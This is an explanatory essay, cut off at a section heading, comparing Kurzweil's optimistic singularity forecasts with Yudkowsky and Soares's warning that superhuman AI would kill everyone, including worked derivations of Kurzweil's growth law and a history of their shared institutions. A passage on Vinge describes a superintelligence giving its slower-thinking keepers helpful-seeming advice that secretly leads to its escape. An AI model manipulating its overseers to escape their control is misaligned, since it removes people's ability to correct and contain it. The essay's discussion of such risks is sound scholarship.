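# Kurzweil's "The Singularity Is Nearer" (2024) and Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025)

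## The two books and the terms they share

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are books for general readers about what happens once machines become more intelligent than people. Kurzweil expects people to join their brains to computers by 2045 and to live longer and better as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a machine far more capable than people, it will kill everyone, and they want a worldwide stop to the development of such machines. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky used to agree much more. In the early 2000s, both looked forward to an event they called the singularity, though they meant slightly different things by it.

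### The books and their authors

Viking published *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* in the United States on 25 June 2024, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain. The book has 419 pages, with an appendix, notes and an index starting on page 293. It is the sequel to Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller. Publication slipped from 2021 to 2022 and then to 2024, by which time he could write about GPT-4. The chapters move from intelligence and personal identity to living standards, jobs and health, then to a twenty-page chapter called "Peril".

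Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an inventor who worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls discovering computers at twelve and buying parts for his own machines from surplus shops on Canal Street in Manhattan. In 1968 he ran his program for matching high-school students to colleges on a computer that rented for a thousand dollars an hour and had one megabyte of core memory. The falling price of computing has been his subject ever since. The jacket of the 2024 book lists him as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google.

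Little, Brown and Company published the 256-page *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and the British edition has the milder *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The book reached the New York Times bestseller lists within weeks.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, born in 1989, studied computer science and economics, worked at Microsoft and Google, and left Google for MIRI in 2014. He became its executive director in 2015 and has been its president since 2023. He has recently prioritized warning the public over technical research.

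### Machine intelligence and how a language model learns

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people across intellectual work. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, didn't qualify because it could only play chess, though it played better than nearly everyone alive. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, strategy and designing more AI.

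Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, even after it becomes more capable than they are. Yudkowsky used to call this the problem of "friendly AI". He and Soares trace the phrase "AI alignment problem" to a paper they wrote with two colleagues in 2014.

The AI systems that both books discuss are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is essentially an enormous formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next in a passage. If the passage begins "The capital of France is", the network might give "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The training software scores this prediction by the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.20, or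 about 1.61. A probability of 1 for the correct token would score zero. The software then calculates which way to change each weight to lower the score, and moves all the weights a tiny step in those directions. Perhaps "Paris" now gets 0.21 and the score falls to 1.56. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, because good prediction requires grammar, facts and some reasoning. Developers then train it further by having people rate its answers, or having software check its solutions to mathematical and programming problems, and adjusting the weights to make highly rated or correct answers more likely. This second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

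Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and researchers can read only a little of what they encode. Much of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on this, because it means that developers can build a capable system without having specified what it will pursue. Kurzweil focuses more on what the models produce. *The Singularity Is Nearer* cites GPT-4 and Gemini, which turn instructions in ordinary language into computer code, among the signs that progress has kept to the schedule he predicted.

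### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. In physics it is the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Kurzweil borrows the word as a metaphor and warns against taking it literally, since exponential growth never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, and at every date it is still a finite number. (A quantity that grows as 1/(T − t) is different: it really does run off to infinity at time T.)

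In March 2000, Yudkowsky wrote to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* to complain about loose use of the word "singularity". Its columnist had defined the singularity by the rapid pace of change and the steep graphs of processing power. Yudkowsky objected that this was not the historical meaning, though people often used the word that way. He reposted the letter in an email the following year (Yudkowsky, 2001). In the essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) separated three ideas that people had confused and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

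He called one of them accelerating change, and named Kurzweil first among its advocates. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances. People expect about as much change as they have already lived through, which is too little because the pace keeps rising. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given invention will arrive, including human-level AI. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which says that each generation of information technology helps to build the next, is a strong claim of this kind. His case for 2045, rather than an unspecified time this century, depends on it.

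The event horizon idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. According to Time magazine, he took the word "singularity" from astrophysics in the 1980s. His best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The paper defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term, but Vinge himself quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut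 of technical riches".

The strong form of this idea is that nobody can predict anything about the world after the arrival of a mind that outclasses people at everything. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess at its level, and could then beat the world champion too. The strong form follows if the same holds for a mind that is better than people at everything. The core claim is weaker. Human brains have produced all technology and all social progress so far, and a future that other minds produce would differ in kind from the past.

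Vinge's paper deserves a closer look, because it contains early versions of much that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky later fell out over. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that "wake up"
- large networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

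Kurzweil's merger belongs to the third route, and the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear belongs to the first. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, and he doubted that anyone could confine a superintelligence. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year in what felt to the masters like half a minute, and would sooner or later give them helpful advice that also led to the prisoner's escape. He also thought prohibition would fail, because the military and economic advantages of automation were so large that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He expected superhuman intelligence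 within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Vinge's use of the word "singularity". It comes from the British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought such a machine more likely than not before the year 2000. He was in favour of building one, and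 his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on doing so early. Vinge objected that Good had not followed his own argument through, because such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Yudkowsky put his own name beside Good's, and his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long study of the growth of machine intelligence, opens with Good's article. The strong claim of this school compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements, counting the first. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements for every one at the start, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The outcome therefore depends on whether *k*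 exceeds one, an empirical question that Good's two steps do not settle.

Yudkowsky drew these distinctions because the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone makes a prediction for 2099 by extending today's curve for computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon, because it requires predicting what minds we cannot follow will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because the speed of human thought set the old pace, and research would now run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky was annoyed to see the three ideas mixed into "Singularity paste". Writers still combine them. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, for example, describes Good's intelligence explosion as what Kurzweil "would later name the Singularity", which leaves out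 Vinge and treats two different ideas as one.

Kurzweil's definition draws on more than one of these schools. By "the Singularity" he means the event in which nanotechnology lets people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power by millions. He gets the date from trends, as the school of accelerating change would. But he says he chose the metaphor because people can't comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence, which is close to Vinge's view. Kurzweil differs in expecting people to cross the horizon, because their minds will grow fast enough to adapt as the change happens.

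Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean the creation of a mind more intelligent than any human, whether or not human brains had merged with machines. According to the jacket of Kurzweil's British edition, AI will pass human levels by the end of this decade, become "superintelligent" during the 2030s, and connect directly to human brains by 2045. Under Yudkowsky's definition, that timetable puts the singularity in the 2030s at the latest. Kurzweil's Singularity would arrive after people had lived alongside superintelligent machines for years, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to survive those years.

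### Singularitarians

A singularitarian, broadly, is someone who thinks that a singularity is likely and that people should act to make it go well. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. According to Yudkowsky's account, preserved on the Alignment Forum, Plus "didn't do much with it", so Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of the word, got it, and redefined it to involve activism.

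In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky redefined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". He put rough percentages on the work: 25% for helping when a chance comes up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He also set two further conditions. The singularity had to be a natural event brought about by technology, with no mysticism in it, and it had to be for everyone, which excluded anyone who hoped to upload his own mind first and leave the rest of humanity behind. He was less strict about the meaning of "singularity" than in his letter to the magazine, and still accepted people who used the word to mean only drastic change through faster technological progress.

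Yudkowsky wanted the label because he was building a movement. He hoped that a shared name and a short list of principles would unite its members and strengthen their commitments, and he offered them the hope of endless growth for every human being.

Kurzweil adopted the word "singularitarian" in 2005, in a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He applied it to anyone who understood the Singularity and had reflected on what it meant for his or her own life, a less demanding test that did not require joining anyone's programme. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians". On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier, including the *Principles*, "completely obsolete".

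## 1996 to 2005: what Kurzweil and Yudkowsky first predicted

Around 2000, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both wanted a singularity but disagreed about what would produce it. Kurzweil expected it to come from ordinary business competition, through millions of small improvements that each paid for themselves. Yudkowsky thought somebody had to set out to build the first mind smarter than a human, and he founded an institute to do it.

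### Deriving the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which makes forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the raw computing power of a human brain by about 2020. He also expected machines to routinely pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029, and people and computers to have merged by 2099. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) put the theory into equations. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dated the Singularity to 2045 and included a tidier version of the derivation in an appendix called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

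The idea behind the equations is that engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Kurzweil makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

And knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers make for faster research:

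dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows faster the more of it there is. The solution is an exponential, W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), where exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. Since V is proportional to W, computing power grows exponentially too. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years indefinitely.

Kurzweil's data did not quite fit a plain exponential, which has a constant doubling time. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

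He explained the difference by investment. Better computers sell, so companies spend more on making them. At Kurzweil's own speech-recognition company, the previous version of the software fetched perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and the company couldn't give away the version before that. Let N be total spending on computation, and suppose that it also grows exponentially, N = c₃ exp(c₄t). If knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times computing power, then

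dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

The multiplier in front of W used to be constant, and now it grows exponentially itself. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

which is an exponential inside an exponential, or a double exponential.

Kurzweil gets this last step wrong in the 2001 essay. He writes the solution as a constant raised to the power t, with the result raised to a multiple of t, and calls it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so his formula is equivalent to a constant raised to a multiple of t². Its growth rate rises linearly, whereas the growth rate of a true double exponential rises exponentially. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

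The algebra is correct, but that doesn't make the law true. Nobody measures knowledge (W) separately from computer speed (V), so together the two assumptions amount to saying that computers improve in proportion to how good they already are. That is close to assuming the exponential growth that the assumptions are meant to explain. Other assumptions are just as easy to write down. If dW/dt = W^a, knowledge grows exponentially when a is exactly 1, but when a is 2 it grows as 1/(T − t) and reaches infinity at time T. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed instead that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = exp(W). If computers then do all the research, knowledge grows as −ln(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1.

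Kurzweil works through several such cases in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* and rejects them. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy, and he thinks the data match a double exponential. He does not discuss values of a below 1. If a is one half, knowledge grows only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Two of the better objections to Kurzweil are essentially that the feedback is weaker than he assumed and that the money will stop growing.

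### From a curve to a date

To get dates, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his 49 machines. The logarithm (to base 10) of calculations per second per $1,000 is

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000, when the doubling time is 1.2 years.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023. It buys 2 × 10²⁶, enough for the ten billion brains he counts as the human race, by about 2049. In 2005 he lowered the estimate for one brain to 10¹⁶ and added a higher one, 10¹⁹, for simulating the details of every neuron. Because the curve is so steep, a brain estimate a thousand times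 too low would delay these dates by only about nine years, and one a million times too low by about seventeen.

The second exponential matters more for later dates. If the growth rate had stayed at the formula's value for 2000, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2026 instead of 2023, and the whole human race's worth in about 2066 instead of 2049.

The choice of 2045 depends on how much machine intelligence one thinks is enough to transform human life, because an exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upwards. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year. By his formula, that sum would buy some 24 million times the computing power of all human brains in 2045, and a billion times their power in 2049.

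The forecast also depends on new kinds of hardware continuing to appear. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end no later than 2019. But integrated circuits were already the fifth technology to sustain the growth in computing power, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. The four earlier transitions are decent evidence that a fifth will happen, but they don't guarantee that it will happen on time.

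Kurzweil had much less evidence for his claims outside computing. He claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling every ten years gives about 14,800, but he also assumed that the acceleration would itself speed up. His evidence was a list of milestones running from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and someone who chose different milestones could get a different rate. He also applied his law of accelerating returns to the stock market. In January 2001, after the dot-com boom had peaked, he wrote that share prices ought to triple once investors understood exponential growth, adding $40 trillion to the world's wealth. He conceded that this understanding would spread only gradually.

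### Does the brain get harder to understand?

Kurzweil said in 2001 that computing power alone doesn't make a mind. It also takes the "software of intelligence," and he thought the most compelling source for that was the human brain. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, eventually from the inside with nanobots (robots the size of blood cells or smaller), then work out the method each region uses and copy it. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had built working software that imitated part of the human hearing system. Kurzweil said such simulations needed about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons they replaced could theoretically perform.

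Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves criticized this part of the theory in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 MIT Technology Review article. Allen's case, as summarized in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, starts from the same point about software. People could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, which Allen thought unlikely.

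He and Greaves called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. A computer has billions of identical transistors, while evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". In the terms of Kurzweil's equations, knowledge still grows, but each new piece takes more work than the last, and a falls below 1. The neuroscientist David Linden had a similar complaint about the 2005 book, that data about the brain might be growing exponentially but insight was growing only linearly.

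Kurzweil answered this kind of objection ten years before Allen wrote. The connections in an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes to record. The human genome, which contains the brain's initial design, holds only about a billion bytes, and removing the redundant ones leaves roughly a hundred million, about the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. He concluded that most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeated patterns and from experience, so an engineer doesn't need to copy every connection.

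This is a good argument against the idea that the brain's design is endlessly complicated. It is weaker evidence that people will understand the design soon, because a short program can still be very hard to read, and this one runs inside a growing embryo. Kurzweil also says that interaction with the world multiplies the brain's complexity by more than ten million, and any copy would need a source for that added complexity.

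Much of this dispute no longer matters, because AI developers have since built large language models without brain scans, by the route Allen called creating an equivalent from scratch. Kurzweil had listed something like it among his alternatives in 2001, when he suggested training neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature. He was wrong about which route would be most productive. Allen may have been right that progress in neuroscience would slow, but any slowdown there didn't stop developers from building the models.

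### John Quiggin's knife-edge

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) asked whether cheap computing would change the economy at all. He dismissed most of Kurzweil's case and thought only Moore's law was worth taking seriously. In his view, nothing in recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill, and nanotechnology was mostly hype. He thought progress outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl, and that the average American spent more time in the car getting to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

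If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Quiggin saw two possible results. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, as it had taken over photography and music, and those industries would then improve at the speed of computers. Productivity in communications had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, but once communications went digital, around 1990, the rate of technical progress jumped to 70 per cent. A few years of progress at that rate across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant.

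Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly buyers respond to a fall in price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same as before. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much, and spending doubles. With an elasticity of one half, they buy about 1.4 times as much, and spending falls by almost a third. Computing therefore takes a growing share of the economy if the elasticity stays above 1, and a shrinking share if it stays below 1. Familiar growth of about 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Economists call this a knife-edge result, because a small change in the elasticity tips the economy one way or the other. Quiggin judged that the elasticity was a bit above 1, "but not a lot".

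In the second half of his derivation, Kurzweil simply assumes that N, the spending on computation, will keep growing exponentially. His double exponential depends on that growth, and Quiggin's elasticity helps to determine whether it will continue.

In the review, Quiggin suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing, but he mistakenly called such problems "polynomial". A reader pointed out that exponential growth in computing power produces faster than steady progress on a polynomial problem, and Quiggin replied that he "must have been half-asleep". His suggestion still makes sense for problems that do need exponentially more computing for steady improvement.

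Quiggin was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, and called it "best considered as science fiction". But he would not rule out a burst of growth driven by information technology, and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for. Quiggin (2012) saw little to change when he reposted the piece seven years later as *Singularity review repost*. Quiggin (2026) republished it on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away.

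A second repost, on 29 November, is more useful. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the old test to the AI boom. The price of using AI models was falling fast and demand was rising fast, but it was unclear whether demand would rise fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. If superintelligent agents emerged, AI would take over the economy. Otherwise, it might transform fields such as programming and mathematics but leave others much as they were, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but said nobody could tell for sure. His test cannot show how intelligent the machines will become, but it separates the question of how cheap computing gets from that of how much of life it changes, which Kurzweil tends to treat as one.

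### Kurzweil's answer to Bill Joy

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He warned that engineered germs and self-replicating nanobots could bring back the plagues of earlier centuries, and he called for relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research because it is too dangerous.

Kurzweil and Joy often appeared on stage together as optimist and pessimist, and Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanobots were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that this might be true at the present rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so that much progress would take only 25 years. (Strictly, doubling every decade gives 30.) He thought the dangers were real and expected them sooner than most of Joy's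 critics did.

He disagreed about how much to give up. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted people to renounce modern technology. Kurzweil rejected that, but he quoted Kaczynski at length on the impossibility of keeping technology's good parts and discarding the bad, and agreed with him on that point. Kurzweil also opposed giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology. He argued that there was no single project to stop, because thousands of companies and laboratories were making things smaller, each for its own reasons. He thought a country that tried would commit "economic suicide" and deny treatment to millions of cancer patients. The research would continue underground, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would end up with all the expertise.

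Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization founded by Eric Drexler, had proposed that researchers agree never to build machines that could reproduce in the natural environment. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, had suggested that self-replicating machines should have to fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server instead of carrying them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, computer-assisted surveillance and defensive technologies.

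Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences against self-replicating machines could work. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus measures had kept the damage to a small fraction of the networks' benefits. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that people would respond far more seriously to something that could. That is probably true, but antivirus programmers learned by cleaning up after thousands of attacks that everyone survived, and nobody would get that practice if the first escape of a self-replicating machine were a catastrophe.

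### Dangerous AI in Kurzweil's early work

In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil discusses the dangers of germs, runaway nanobots, and governments or criminals who use nanobots to spy on people or control their thoughts. He does not discuss the danger of an AI with aims of its own, although he doesn't expect people to stay in charge. Earlier in the same essay he writes that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people only imagine they have a hand on the plug.

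He was not alarmed, because he thought of the new minds as human. They would grow out of a civilization that already combined people and machines, and people would join with them. To anyone who chose to remain unenhanced, the superhuman intelligences would look like "transcendent servants", satisfying human wishes with a trivial part of their power. He expected this because the machines would revere the biological heritage they came from. He does not explain how the machines would acquire this reverence, or why it would last once they could redesign themselves.

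In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil counted out-of-control AI among the risks. For genetic engineering and nanotechnology, he described specific defences, such as monitoring for new pathogens and limited moratoriums. For AI, he thought the best protection was to strengthen liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in human society, because AI would be embedded in that society and reflect its values. He also mentioned Yudkowsky's work on how an AI might remain friendly to people once it could rewrite its own design.

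In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the book good but said it failed to address the dangers of AI adequately, while it covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail. The criticism is fair, because Kurzweil's protection works only if an AI that lives among people comes to care about what they care about, and he gives little reason to think it would.

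### Yudkowsky's race to the singularity

Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge. In the post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he describes taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reading, on page 47, that history would reach a point "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

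A few months later he published *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced on a mailing list on 18 November 1996 in a message addressed to "all humans on the planet Earth" (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay was meant to convince readers that people cannot comprehend beings more intelligent than themselves, so discussing life after the singularity was futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

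Those two ideas are hard to reconcile. If nobody can say anything about the world after the singularity, including whether it will be good, then hurrying towards it needs some other justification.

The same message announced a page on enhancing human intelligence with existing technology. The page was named after "Algernon's Law", Yudkowsky's rule that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The reasoning is that if a simple change to the brain had helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, evolution would probably have made it already. The rule allows for enhancements that evolution could not reach, or whose drawbacks no longer matter, but it suggests that improving a brain is less straightforward than adding memory to a computer.

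By 1998 Yudkowsky was willing to speculate about life after Vinge's singularity. *Singularity Analysis* offered what he called "a series of educated guesses" (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he based on *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his long document about designing such an AI. His attention had moved from how strange a superhuman mind would be to how someone might program one.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach the singularity, and proposed an institution to carry them out. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. The goal of building the AI stayed the same, but the details soon changed. In a note he later added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that it might be unnecessary to start a whole AI industry, as he had wanted to, and that the institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open-source software, which anyone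 can read and modify.

Yudkowsky's project was very different from Kurzweil's. In Kurzweil's account, the singularity arrives without anyone planning it. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". In his view, a small group with the right design might bring it about early, but it might not happen for years even if the world were full of cheap computers.

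It also meant that the builders' choices mattered far more. Kurzweil could trust a whole civilization to pass on its values gradually through millions of products, whereas Yudkowsky's plan depended on one machine and its designers. He later saw the danger in that. After Kurzweil's 2005 book appeared, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's purpose in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper still began with Good's intelligence explosion, but the institute, which Yudkowsky had founded to reach the singularity, now aimed to reduce the risk that such an explosion would end in catastrophe.

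## 2006 to 2022: from shared institutions to opposed conclusions

By 2005 Yudkowsky's institute was trying to prevent a disaster that Kurzweil thought people could manage. They still had enough in common to run a conference together for most of the next seven years.

### The Singularity Summits

In April 2006, the Singularity Institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program were about to hold a day of talks on superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and warned that seats were going fast. According to MIRI's web page *Singularity Summit*, the conference was founded by the institute, Kurzweil and the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. More than 2,000 people came, according to *The Year Was 2006*, a newsletter's look back at the event. In his keynote, Kurzweil repeated his 2029 date for AI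 passing the Turing test and said that civilization would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s.

The Summit became annual, and Kurzweil also served on the institute's board. In 2008 he spoke on exponential progress and debated the Singularity with the journalists John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. Other speakers there covered robots and unemployment, social robots, and an open-source project to build human-level AI. In 2009 the Summit moved to the 92nd Street Y in New York, and Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees and a weekend ticket price of $498. Kurzweil spoke again, and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute spoke about how to shape the intelligence explosion. Thiel, another speaker, had given the institute more than $100,000.

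Kurzweil and Salamon both thought that greater-than-human intelligence was coming and that most people were ignoring it. They differed on how much deliberate work a good outcome would take, but someone attending that weekend could enjoy both talks without settling that question.

The institutions separated over branding. Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University in 2008, which Fortune (2017) describes as an institute focused on world-changing technologies. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute would concentrate more on research. The institute also agreed to change its name, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explaining that the change was meant to stop people confusing the two organizations (MIRI, 2013). *The Singularity Wars*, a forum post about the change, called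 the new name accurate but perhaps too broad, since it would suit any AI laboratory. Kurzweil joined Google around the time of the sale to work on software that understands language.

### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

While the Summits were still running, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his early views. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997" and says that Eliezer1997 took a mysterious view of morality and thought a superintelligence would be moral. He assumed that right and wrong were there to be discovered, like facts of physics, so a mind that was better at discovering things would find out what was right and do it.

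He had an argument for building one quickly even if he was wrong about morality. Let *p* be the probability that something is objectively worth doing, and let *V* be the value of having a superintelligence find out what it is and do it. If nothing is worth doing, then no choice is better than any other, and that case contributes zero. The expected value of building the machine is therefore

*pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0

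which is positive for any *p* above zero, however small. The zero is the mistake. People care about their lives and their children whether or not the universe endorses this. If a superintelligence found no objective morality and killed everyone in pursuit of something else, the loss would be *L*, and the sum becomes *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. With *p* at 1 per cent and *V* equal to *L*, building it is a terrible bet. The argument also assumes that a mind which knows what is right will want to do it, and gives no reason to think so.

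In a 1998 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky answered a member who had said that people should make sure superintelligences would be kind to humans. He wrote that making sure of it would be immoral, as bad as torturing children to death. He thought that a sound design would reach the correct answers by pure logic, and that programmers who added their own moral guesses could only make the design worse.

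By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on friendly AI, at first partly as insurance in case morality turned out not to be objective. His full reversal came later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September 2008, he describes how in late 2002 he worked out what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done. He concluded that success would have been a catastrophe and that his good intentions would not have prevented it. Kurzweil had expected superhuman machines to revere the biology they came from. Yudkowsky had once held a similar hope on different grounds, but he now regarded it as the error that could have killed everyone.

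### The case for friendly AI in 2008

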